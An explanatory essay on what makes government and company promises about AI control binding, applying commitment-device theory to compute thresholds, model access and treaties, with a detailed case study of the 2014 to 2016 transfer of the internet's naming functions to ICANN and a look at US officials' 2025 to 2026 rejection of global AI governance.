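# Binding commitments on who controls AI compute, model access and international AI agreements

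## What makes a promise about control binding

A commitment is a promise to do something or to refrain from doing it. Governments and companies have made many such promises about artificial intelligence, and a good share of them concern control: which body will count the computing power used for AI systems, who may use or inspect the most capable systems, and who will write the international rules. Some of these promises are backed by statute, while others have been made only in press releases. Economists and political scientists have studied for seventy years why some promises are kept and others are broken, mostly in the context of wage negotiations and nuclear threats. Much of their thinking, but not all of it, applies to AI.

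### The powers at stake

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's involvement.

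Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Real chips fall short of their rated speed, so finding the true figure requires the developer's logs or a good estimate of how busy the chips were.

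Counting compute is itself a power, because some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, called a training-compute threshold. Somebody has to choose the number, decide which work counts towards it and obtain the records. Treaty proposals also include compute accounting, the measuring and reporting of compute, to check that all large-scale AI compute in a country went to permitted uses.

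Another power is granting access to a model, which has three levels: using the model, testing it, and holding its weights. Some levels are much easier to revoke than others. A company can close a customer's account in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. Governments restrict access through export controls, which are rules that require a licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person.

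The remaining power is over international agreements on AI. Someone must negotiate the text, interpret it, decide when to amend it, and inspect the parties.

### Kinds of governing body

Promises about control often specify what kind of body will or will not receive a power, and the kinds are easy to confuse. In an intergovernmental body, such as the United Nations, the members are states and their governments make the decisions. In a multistakeholder body, companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share the decisions, and no government has the final say merely because it is a government.

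The European Union fits neither description well. Lawyers call it supranational because its member states have given it the power to make law that applies directly to people and companies. It often makes this law by majority vote, so a rule can bind a country whose government voted against it. The European Commission and the EU's courts can then act against a company or a member state without every member state's consent.

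How much a promise covers depends on which bodies it rules out. In 2014 the US promised not to hand its role in the internet's naming system to governments, but it could still hand that role to a multistakeholder body. Similarly, a government that rejects a United Nations regulator for AI has taken no position on EU law, which may still apply to its companies when they sell in Europe. It also has not ruled out a group of a few allied states, unless its wording covers every intergovernmental body.

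### Public, binding, enforceable

A public assurance is a promise that an official or organisation makes openly, whether or not it is backed by law. A binding rule is one that its addressee has a legal duty to follow. A binding rule may still be unenforceable if it lacks an enforcement mechanism, which is a way to detect a breach, attribute it to the right party and respond with a penalty or remedy. People often confuse these three things, perhaps because a domestic criminal law usually combines them, whereas promises about AI often lack at least one.

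The voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 are public but not binding. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on them and found an average score of 53%, and 17% on the promise to keep model weights secure. The scores rest on what the companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed little about it would score badly. This is also a weakness of the promise, because outsiders cannot hold a company to account if they cannot tell whether it has neglected security or just not disclosed it.

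A binding rule can also require very little. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) examines the military alliances that states have signed since 1945. He reports that every one of those treaties contains flexible language that lets a signatory stay out of an ally's war and, allowing for that language, he finds no clear violation of any of them. So a perfect record of compliance may only mean that the drafters kept the obligations loose. A treaty on AI whose parties promise "appropriate" oversight could go unbroken for decades for the same reason.

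Very often, a partner can rely on a legal duty because it can do something about a breach. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because anyone it might harm would have little reason to trust its word. Similarly, a government that refuses all outside courts and inspectors keeps its freedom but makes its promises less credible.

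### Ways of binding oneself

Schelling's essay is the starting point for the study of commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that penalize breaking a promise or make breaking it impossible. His main example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000, but saying so doesn't prove it. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The bet gives him an incentive to refuse a higher price, so a seller who knows about it has reason to believe him.

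The bet in the story works only if the seller knows about it, because a secret commitment constrains the buyer without persuading the seller. The third party must also be unwilling to make a deal with the seller. Otherwise, the seller could offer him a modest sum to release the buyer, and the bet would no longer bind the buyer. So when a promise about AI depends on the consent of an outside body, it matters what that body wants and who can influence it.

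Schelling's buyer commits himself in order to hold firm, whereas a government that promises not to use a power is trying to reassure others. Schelling treats reassuring promises separately because they are made to the other party in the bargain, who can legitimately release the promisor. The buyer and the government may both be tempted to break their commitments later.

Four decades later the political scientist James Fearon separated two ways in which a costly act can lend weight to a leader's word. In the account of Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, leaders who tie their hands create a cost that they will pay later, and only if they go back on what they said. Leaders who sink costs pay now, whatever happens afterwards, as when they mobilise troops. A sunk cost can show that the leader cares. It does nothing to the later choice, because the money has gone either way.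 Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, filled in the rest of the grid:

| | Paid whatever the promisor does | Depends on what the promisor does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs: the promisor recovers some of the outlay by keeping its word |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tied hands: the promisor pays only if it breaks its word |

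For a promise about control, the right-hand column matters most. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would not persuade them, because a state with aggressive plans has even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm while it builds. It would willingly accept the same costs and break its promise later. This argument bears on a 2023 scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which sorted AI policies under the same four headings and listed accounting tools for AI chips in data centres among the installment costs. The expense of such accounting probably binds nobody, and the accounting is valuable instead for what it lets other people see.

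#### The price of breaking one's word

The best-known way for a leader to make a promise binding is to make it in public. Voters, or others whose support the leader needs, may then punish the leader for breaking it, which political scientists call an audience cost. In Fearon's model, from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the audience cost of backing down rises as a public confrontation goes on.

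Evidence from real crises gives much less support to the idea of audience costs. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of these costs. Leaders avoided threats that would lock them in. Publics cared far more about whether a policy turned out well than about whether it matched an earlier speech, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders also had excuses ready, such as that the opponent's action was not of the type the threat had covered. Reiter goes further and argues that states generally avoid tying their hands over war at all.

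Both works concern threats to fight, and Reiter explicitly does not extend his claim to other fields, where flexibility may be worth less. In a survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite, audience costs did make assurances more credible. Still, they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. That doubt seems right, and it applies well beyond their case. The political penalty for breaking a promise will tend to be small when the promise benefits foreigners but only people at home could punish the breach.

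#### Other people's consent

A promise binds more firmly when the promisor needs the consent of someone else, called a veto player, to change course. Schelling gives the example of an American negotiator whose position Congress has fixed by law. If everyone can see that Congress will not meet in time to change the law, the negotiator cannot give way, and foreign partners know it. An executive order lacks this protection because a president can revoke it without a vote of Congress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records how later presidential action revoked the orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. A statute would have been harder to undo, but only for as long as the legislature wanted to keep it. If a veto player changes its mind along with the promisor, requiring its consent does little more than delay the change.

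#### Conditions in a procedure

A promisor can also write the promise into a decision procedure, so that an official may act only if a stated test is met. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that left instructors unable to change a grade once they had recorded it, which spared them a lot of pleading. Such rules work when the test is precise. In 1950 the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that countries with sound policies would receive larger allotments. Schelling thought the plan "suffered from implausibility" because the agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalized.

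Making a promise precise often means tying it to something observable that only approximates what people care about. Firms pay sales staff by sales because they cannot see effort. Similarly, lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but they set thresholds on training compute because FLOP are easier to count.

#### Giving the power away

The strongest way to make a promise binding is to remove the option of breaking it. In Schelling's example, two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy the island's usefulness. Patell and Guest call the AI version a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make the feared conduct difficult or impossible, such as building only systems that reliably refuse to take part in it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and that rivals would also have to make sure that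 no secret system existed elsewhere.

Handing a power to another body is a more common way to achieve the same end. The former holder then needs the new holder's agreement, a new law or force to get the power back. But the new holder has its own interests and may pass the power on. Irreversibility can also run in only one direction. A developer that has promised to keep its model weights private can still decide to publish them at any time, but once it does, it permanently gives up control of them.

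### When a promise breaks

These devices all act on one comparison. A party that weighs its interests will break a promise when

**G > P + (q × S)**

where G is the gain from breaking it, P is the political cost, q is the chance of a legal sanction and S is the size of that sanction. The product q × S is the expected legal cost.

G is whatever the promisor gains by defecting, such as a lead over a competitor, a military advantage or a saving on compliance. It rises as the power at stake becomes more valuable, so a promise that was easy to make about a weak AI system may become very hard to keep once systems are strong. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a state that AI had made far richer.

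P covers lost votes, lost trust, and the resignations, boycotts and retaliation that follow a breach. P is higher when the promise is public and clearly worded, and the more often the promisor will need to be believed in future dealings. P also depends on who is in charge. Patell and Guest point out that a country's aims can change when its officials do, so a successor who never made the promise may feel little embarrassment about dropping it.

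Before a sanction can be imposed, somebody must detect the breach, attribute it to the right party and then choose to act, so the chance of a sanction, q, is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, the chance of attribution after detection is 80%, and the chance that the authority then imposes a penalty is 25%. The chance of a sanction is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10%. If the fine is $200 million, the expected legal cost is only $20 million. A company that stands to gain $50 million, and puts the political damage at $10 million, will break the rule. Doubling the fine would raise the combined legal and political cost only to $50 million, the same as the gain. If instead the authority always acted on a proven breach, q would rise to 40% and the expected legal cost to $80 million, and the company would comply.

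The condition is a simplification. Officials obey many laws without working out the odds, and nobody can put a dollar figure on most of P. It also leaves out the option of withdrawing lawfully, on notice, after which the promisor can do as it likes. Since withdrawal brings no sanction, a rational party would withdraw rather than take a larger loss by breaching, unless it could not wait out the notice period. A heavy penalty therefore does less to bind the parties than it seems to if the treaty lets them leave after a few months.

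### Questions to put to any commitment

An account of who decides should name the person or body that can exercise the power in practice, including whoever interprets the terms. If a company promises outsiders access "where appropriate" and judges for itself what is appropriate, it still decides whether they get access.

Whether a promise is binding depends partly on who can detect a breach. Without detection, q is zero and P is little higher, since an audience cannot punish a breach it never hears about. Verification means checking a party's claims about its own conduct without having to trust that party. A company's published report on itself does not meet that standard, even if the company is honest.

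Whether a promise about control is binding depends partly on who can punish a breach. That body needs legal authority, something of value that it can take away, and the will to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that, under AI laboratories' voluntary commitments, no external mechanism takes over if a laboratory's internal governance fails.

How binding a promise is depends partly on how the promisor can withdraw it. A leader can drop a promise made in a speech by giving another speech, but repealing a statute takes a legislature, and leaving a treaty usually requires notice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter proposal, in which users could lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. They could not lift the lock early, and other parties would have proof that it was in place. Each side would promise to renew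 its lock well before it expired, so a failure to renew would give the others some warning. The hardware does not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

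## The US promise not to hand internet naming to governments, 2014 to 2016

In March 2014 the United States announced that it meant to give up its role in running the internet's naming system, and promised that no government or intergovernmental organisation would take its place. The promise was one sentence in a press release from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. No statute backed the promise, but NTIA kept it. By the time of the transfer in the autumn of 2016, it had become a condition that the planners, and then NTIA, checked in writing.

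### What NTIA controlled

Computers find each other on the internet by numeric addresses. The domain name system, or DNS, lets people use names such as example.org instead. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .fr and so on) and where to find it. Almost every computer on the internet relies on that one list, so whoever approves changes to it could in principle take a whole country's domain offline.

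The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that private-sector groups set up in 1998 to coordinate the system. From 2000 it also carried out the IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, under a contract with NTIA. These are record-keeping jobs: processing changes to the root zone, allocating blocks of internet addresses to regional registries, and keeping the lists of codes that internet protocols use. If the operator of .fr wanted to change its entry, it sent a request to ICANN. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure and authorised the change, and the American company Verisign entered it in the file.

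NTIA called its role "limited and clerical in nature" in its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016). It exercised no judgment over individual requests and had no part in managing addresses or protocol codes. That is a fair account of the daily work, but NTIA also chose who held the contract, and it opened the 2012 award to competition. Paul Rosenzweig, a consultant who had told the US Senate of his doubts about the transfer, looked back on it in *The IANA Transition at Five* (2021). He describes the authority that came with the contract as arguably vast or limited, depending on one's perspective. Other governments objected that only one country had it.

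### Why the United States wanted to leave

The US government had always described its role as temporary. In 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS, and the department's 1998 policy statement committed it to letting the private sector take the lead. The government began the last step sixteen years later. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took part in many of these events and recounts them in *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025). He said in an interview, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix 2025), that the government kept its role because people did not trust ICANN to do the right thing. ICANN had allowed elections for some of its board seats, and critics won several of them. The rest of the board excluded the critics from its decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections.

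According to Mueller, two events changed minds in Washington. In late 2012, at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, other governments attacked the United States for promoting multistakeholder governance while keeping a special power for itself. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American electronic surveillance. ICANN had nothing to do with the surveillance, but the disclosures made any special US power over the internet harder to defend. A 2022 retrospective by seven participants, Drazek, Carter and colleagues, lists the same two events among the pressures of the time.

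Some governments wanted a treaty organisation to run the IANA functions, and critics in the United States feared that a US withdrawal would lead to this. NTIA gave its assurance to rule that out.

### The assurance and its legal weight

On 14 March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to convene the interested parties and develop a plan. The plan needed broad community support and had to meet four criteria:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model;
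- maintain the security, stability and resiliency of the DNS;
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners of the IANA services around the world;
- maintain the openness of the internet.

NTIA added that it would not accept a plan that replaced its role with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution." Read literally, this promise covers only one future decision by NTIA, not what ICANN or anyone else might do afterward.

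The promise was also easy to keep. NTIA's role would stay the same until it received a suitable plan. The contract ran to 30 September 2015, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA could extend it as far as September 2019. If the planners had proposed handing the functions to the ITU, NTIA could have refused and carried on as before, which made its promise to reject such a plan more credible.

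The announcement linked the assurance to two resolutions supporting the multistakeholder model, which the Senate and the House had passed unanimously in 2012. Concurrent resolutions have no legal force, so they did not bind NTIA as a statute would bind Schelling's negotiator. They did make a breach politically harder, because NTIA would have had to defy a position that no member of either house had opposed. In a set of reactions collected by ICANN (2014), one member of Congress insisted that the contract should "under no circumstances" go to a government. NTIA soon repeated the assurance in *Promoting Internet Growth and Innovation Through Multistakeholder Internet Governance* (2014) to answer people who thought that the United States was abandoning the internet.

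### How the sentence became a test

ICANN set up a coordination group, which in September 2014 asked for one plan each from the communities that dealt with names, addresses and protocol codes. ICANN's *CWG-RFP5*, which contains the names group's working papers, already listed five NTIA requirements that November: the four criteria and the assurance. The group had to explain in writing how its plan met each one.

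The coordination group's assessment form still listed only the four criteria. In January 2015 Mueller, a member of the group, asked it to add the assurance as "a fifth criterion that must be met." Alhadeff (2015), in *Minor addition to the proposal assessment form*, agreed to add it as a criterion or precondition. The names group was already working to five requirements, so the change mostly matched the form to what the planners had been told to do. It still mattered a little because the coordination group would check all three plans against that form before NTIA saw them.

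ICANN sent the finished plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016. Eggerton's *NTIA Hopes to Vet Domain Name Hand-Off by June* reports that Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, then presented the assurance as a more specific statement of the first criterion, support for the multistakeholder model. The assurance's formal status had therefore changed twice in two years, though its content had stayed the same.

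NTIA published its assessment in June 2016. Fifteen federal agencies and White House offices had helped turn the criteria into detailed questions, which NTIA answered separately for each part of the plan. The question of government control was simple for addresses and protocol codes, because NTIA had no operational role there for a government to take over. The regional address registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open standards body that maintains protocols, would oversee ICANN's work under their own agreements.

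The names plan needed more scrutiny. It created a new ICANN affiliate to do the work, a committee made up mainly of customers to monitor it, and periodic review teams. Governments could send one non-voting liaison to the committee and one representative to each review team, which NTIA judged too little to let them dominate either. NTIA's check on root zone changes had worried other governments for years. The plan abolished the check rather than giving it to another body, because the names group thought it added little to security.

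The weakness of this test is that NTIA judged whether it had kept its own promise, and it had already announced that it wanted to give up its role. Outsiders could at least check its judgment. NTIA published its answers with reasons and citations, and the planners had held more than 600 meetings and calls and exchanged 33,000 messages on mailing lists. Congress had also asked the Government Accountability Office to review the process, and NTIA adopted the office's recommendation for a more structured evaluation. A panel of corporate governance experts separately judged the chance of a takeover by one or more governments to be "extremely remote."

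### Disputes over what counted as intergovernmental

People began to argue about the wording within a day. In *US to relinquish control of Internet*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Levine (2014) pointed out that the ITU had 193 member countries and over 700 private-sector and academic members, and could describe itself as a public-private partnership. "Sounds totally multistakeholder to me," he joked. The loophole would have been real if NTIA had ruled out only organisations that called themselves intergovernmental. The words "government-led" close most of it, because they also cover a body that has hundreds of corporate members but leaves its decisions to governments.

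The ITU did not openly bid for the role. Its secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, welcomed the announcement in a statement that CircleID (2014) published, and supported a model "free from regulation by any one government." That phrase would allow regulation by many governments acting together, which NTIA had refused to accept.

Country-code domains such as .fr and .au were a harder case. The names plan cited a 2003 United Nations summit text that invited governments to manage or supervise their own country's domain. In July 2015 Narelle Clark, a member of the coordination group, wondered whether this conflicted with the assurance. Her colleague Lynn St. Amour thought it did not, because governments already had a part in running many of these domains and NTIA had no authority over other countries' domains, so there was nothing for a government to "replace." In the same exchange, Mueller (2015,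 *Combined proposal assessment*) objected to treating the summit text as a source of policy, because governments had often kept business and civil society out of the negotiations.

St. Amour's reading fits NTIA's wording. It also makes the assurance narrower than it sounds, because governments could keep or even expand their control over part of the naming system as long as they did not get that control from NTIA.

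The most consequential dispute was over how easily ICANN's board could reject advice from governments. Governments take part in ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which had 110 member governments in 2016. In August 2014, five months after NTIA's assurance, ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) proposed requiring a two-thirds vote of the eligible directors to reject the committee's advice. The NCSG, ICANN's group for noncommercial users, quoted the assurance in opposing the change and called its timing "very unwise." A commentary in The Daily Signal objected that the existing rules, at least as written, let a simple majority of the board reject the advice.

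The final plan required 60% of the board to reject the committee's advice. If all sixteen voting directors vote, a simple majority is nine votes, 60% is ten and two-thirds is eleven, so the compromise required one more vote than a simple majority. In return, governments had to accept that the higher threshold protects only advice to which no government on the committee formally objects. The CCWG-Accountability, the working group that wrote this part of the plan, recorded a concern that the committee might otherwise start adopting advice over some governments' objections, leaving ICANN's board to arbitrate between sovereign states.

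### The safeguards in ICANN's bylaws

ICANN's board approved the new bylaws in May 2016, after its own lawyers and independent counsel advised that they matched the plan. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) forbid it to act outside its mission or to regulate the content that internet services carry, and state that it holds no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority." The private sector must lead its policy work, while "duly taking into account" the advice of governments. These clauses match what NTIA described in 2016. However, nobody can challenge a contract for exceeding the mission if it was in force on 1 October 2016.

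Other safeguards distribute power. Five groups within ICANN together form what the bylaws call the Empowered Community: the address registries, the operators of country-code domains, the businesses and civil society groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, ordinary internet users, and the GAC. In its 2016 assessment NTIA gave these thresholds:

| Decision | Vote needed on ICANN's board | Community groups needed |
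|---|---|---|
| Reject government advice that no GAC member opposed | 60% | None |
| Change a standard bylaw | Two-thirds | None, but three groups can reject the change |
| Change a Fundamental Bylaw (structure, mission, accountability) | Three-quarters | Three must approve |
| Remove one director, or begin a binding independent review | None | Three |
| Reject a budget, or remove the whole board | None | Four |

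No community decision can go ahead if more than one group objects. To use a power against the board, one group must file a petition and a second must support it. ICANN then holds a public forum where the board and the community try to settle the matter. If they fail, the groups have 21 days to decide. As a last resort, the Empowered Community can go to court in California, where it has legal standing to enforce its decisions.

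Governments are one of five groups with a say under this scheme. They cannot use or block a community power alone, but they could block one with the support of one other group. They take no part when the other groups challenge how the board handled the GAC's advice, unless an independent review has found that the board broke the bylaws. Government officials still may not serve as voting directors.

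NTIA overstated the case when it concluded that nothing in the plan increased the role of governments. The governments' committee, which had previously only given advice, gained a vote on budgets and directors and a written threshold that protected its unanimous advice. The plan did prevent governments from taking control, which is what the assurance had promised.

Governments also have some influence that voting rules do not limit. Before the board can finally reject the GAC's agreed advice, it must try in good faith to find a solution that both sides accept, which it does not have to do for any other committee. BTW Media, a trade publication, argues that this requirement can shape a decision before any vote takes place. It cites ICANN's 2011 approval of the .XXX domain as proof that the board can refuse governments. In a dispute from 2023 to 2025 over advice on domain auctions, the board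 formally rejected the GAC's original request, but only after consultation had produced a negotiated alternative.

### Opposition in Congress and the courts

NTIA's assurance did not satisfy everyone in Washington. Mueller recalls that about half of the American policy community, which had long praised the multistakeholder model, turned against the transfer once it became a real prospect. Opponents in Congress first used the budget against the transfer. The 2015 spending act barred NTIA from using its funds to give up its responsibility for the DNS, and the 2016 act renewed the ban until 30 September of that year. The 2016 act also required the agency to report on its work every three months, as it did in its *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016).

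The restriction ruled out a transfer on the original date of 30 September 2015, but the plan was not ready by then anyway. Drazek and colleagues think the extra year made the result sturdier.

In June 2016 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have barred NTIA from letting the contract end unless Congress passed a law allowing it. The Senate never voted on the bill. In September Cruz and his allies tried and failed to add another funding restriction to the stopgap bill that would keep the government open. Rosenzweig had proposed a milder measure to the Senate, a trial period for the new structure before the United States committed irrevocably.

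On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in a federal court in Texas. They argued that the administration was giving away government property without Congress's consent and putting free speech online at risk. A judge refused to block the transfer on 30 September, and the contract expired that night.

NTIA replied that it had never had a legal duty to manage the DNS. Congress had not assigned the job to any agency. NTIA bought the service by contract and, like any agency, could stop buying it. This meant NTIA could leave without a vote in Congress, but also that no law required it to keep its assurance. An administration that wanted to hand the functions to the ITU could have made the same argument, and Congress could have stopped it only by acting in time, which it failed to do here.

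### What has held since 2016

NTIA had promised to reject any plan that would hand internet naming to governments. Once the contract lapsed, it had no more plans to review, so the promise had no further effect. Any protection against government control since then has had to come from other sources.

In June 2018, under the Trump administration, NTIA asked for public comment on whether to take the role back, in its *Notice of Inquiry on International Internet Policy Priorities* (2018). Murphy (2018), in *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN*, picked out the most surprising question: "Should the IANA Stewardship Transition be unwound?" The Internet Governance Project, the group that Mueller runs, wrote that Senator Cruz had forced NTIA to ask it. By this time NTIA no longer had a contract to withhold. To take the role back, it would have needed either ICANN's agreement to a new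 contract or an act of Congress, and success would have returned the role to a government. The new arrangements were still operating in 2026, and the threat to reverse them probably did little to restrain anyone.

American law has had a larger effect. In 2020 the Internet Society wanted to sell the company that runs .ORG to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm with ties to a former chief executive of ICANN. More than 800 nonprofits and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights opposed the sale, but Rosenzweig thinks their opposition would probably not have been enough to stop it. California's attorney general, who oversees nonprofits incorporated in the state, such as ICANN, then wrote to ICANN with legal objections, and its board rejected the sale fifteen days later. So a government official decisively checked a body that was supposed to be independent of governments. Brazil and several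 others had earlier wanted ICANN to seek immunity from American law or move its headquarters abroad. They filed a minority report when a working group closed in 2018 without agreeing to either.

Reviewers who began from opposite positions agree that governments have not captured ICANN. Rosenzweig had feared that authoritarian states would gain influence, but in 2021 he found that this fear had not been borne out. Drazek and colleagues, who helped build the new structure and include a Verisign employee, reached the same conclusion in 2022. Their agreement carries some weight, but neither review describes a serious takeover attempt, so the voting thresholds meant to prevent one have not yet been tested.

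The two reviews disagree about ICANN's accountability to its community. Drazek and colleagues regard it as a good sign that nobody had needed the Empowered Community's powers by 2022. The community had begun to use one of those powers much earlier, though it had still never overruled the board. Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes the community's first forum, on a change to the Fundamental Bylaws that needed its approval. Rosenzweig thought the community looked weak. In 2020 ICANN received more than 9,000 comments on a plan to let Verisign raise the price of .COM names, and over 98% of them opposed it. One day after receiving the staff summary, ICANN's chief executive announced that he would sign the agreement.

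Independent review has had more effect. In May 2021 a panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in handling an auction for the .WEB domain, and ICANN had to pay more than $1.5 million in costs and legal fees. A losing bidder brought the complaint; it had a lot of money at stake and didn't need to assemble a coalition.

ICANN used the amendment rules again in 2026, when its board approved changes on 3 May to two articles of the Fundamental Bylaws that deal with oversight of the naming work. According to ICANN's *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 (Customer Standing Committee) and 18*, one change restarts the five-year clock for reviews when a review team delivers its final report, rather than when the team first convenes. This loosens the oversight slightly, because the gap between reviews will grow by roughly the time each one takes. Even this modest procedural change needed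 the community's consent as well as the board's, so the groups held a forum in June, where ICANN (2026) explained their powers. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) certified their approval on 3 July. The rules allow oversight to be loosened in this way whenever enough of the groups agree.

The promise has probably survived mainly because ICANN's customers can leave. The address registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force can each move their work to another operator, and the names community can replace the affiliate that runs the naming functions if it fails and every other remedy is exhausted. A government that captured ICANN might therefore lose these clients. They also need a single root that everyone accepts, so they have a strong reason to resist any change that might split it.

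### How much the assurance caused

The United States would very likely have handed the role to a private body even without the promise. It had planned to since 1997, when, by Mueller's account, the Clinton administration wanted to keep the internet away from intergovernmental institutions like the ITU. People from the registries, companies and engineering groups that used the services wrote the three plans for the handover. Few of them had anything to gain from government control, and two of their plans changed almost nothing.

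The accountability reforms also grew out of distrust of ICANN itself. When ICANN's community met in London in the summer of 2014, its groups for generic domains issued their first joint statement, demanding a way to hold the board to account once NTIA's oversight ended. NTIA made the reforms a condition of the transfer, and it could have done so even if it had never mentioned governments.

The assurance mattered most in the less central parts of the plan, where the role of governments was negotiable. It gave opponents of the two-thirds rule an official text to quote, and the rule came back weaker and with a condition attached. The assurance was again not the only cause, since noncommercial groups had their own reasons to dislike a privileged committee of governments. It also forced the planners to explain what they had written about country-code domains. Finally, it ruled out the ITU from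 the first day, which avoided two years of argument over an option that some governments would have pressed for.

The promise may have had a larger effect in Washington, though this is harder to prove. Critics mainly feared that foreign governments would take over, and NTIA could reply that it had publicly ruled out any such plan and would stay in charge until it had a better one. Cruz and his allies came within days of a funding restriction that would have delayed the transfer, and they might have found the votes if NTIA had not made the promise.

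### ICANN as a model for AI

Some people who worked on internet governance see ICANN as a precedent for AI. Mueller told Hendrix that AI raises much the same problem, because no one state can easily control a global technology and states are too nationalistic and militaristic to govern it together. The transfer is evidence that governments can let a private institution run something of worldwide importance, and that the institution can last.

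The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of the DNS root zone. In a discussion under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* in February 2026, Mark Datysgeld argued that the DNS had a single chokepoint, one list that everyone needs, and that language models have none. Anyone can copy a published model, retrain it and run it where regulators can't see it, and he pointed out that open models already do a great deal on an ordinary consumer graphics card. He accepted that governments can still act on the supply of computing power, on large distribution platforms and on companies that need to comply with the law. His argument is strongest for models whose weights are already public and weaker for the training of the largest new models, which takes more chips than anyone can easily hide.

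Network operators and AI developers also have different incentives. ICANN rarely has to force operators to use the shared root, because an operator that ignores it mostly hurts itself by cutting its users off from everyone else. But an AI developer may gain a lead by ignoring a limit on training that others observe, and a body that only coordinates, as ICANN does, would have no way to stop it.

Chris McElroy wrote in the CircleID article that, to many people, ICANN's release from American oversight felt like a move "to corporate capture." He doubted that a multistakeholder body could work in an industry that needs so much capital. The .COM price rise gives his view some support. A promise to keep governments out does not stop the largest companies from taking control, and in AI those are the companies that such a body would have to restrain.

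NTIA's assurance worked because the agency held a contract that many other governments and much of civil society wanted it to give up, and it could keep the contract until it was satisfied with the terms. US officials had no such contract when they rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations in 2025.

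## The US refusal of global AI governance, 2025 to 2026

Since September 2025, US officials have repeatedly said that no international body should govern AI. These statements are public assurances, like NTIA's 2014 promise. Their wording has changed from speech to speech, and so has the range of arrangements they exclude.

### What officials ruled out

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set the pattern at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI." Read closely, this covers only bodies that try to take control, not treaties that states carry out themselves or technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily. In the same speech, according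 to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Kratsios praised cooperation among statesmen and offered to spread American AI through "dealmaking and diplomacy."

A month later the US delegation took the same position in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) described efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" as counterproductive, so a new organisation outside the UN would not resolve the objection. The delegation still offered to engage "with countries."

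In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios dropped the reference to international bodies. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told a summit of governments and companies, according to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Taken literally, this is a much broader rejection, since countries could govern AI together by agreeing on shared limits without creating an international body. He also warned other governments against international efforts that were "purely symbolic." He instead offered finance for poorer countries to buy American systems, help for their own technology companies, and industry-led standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

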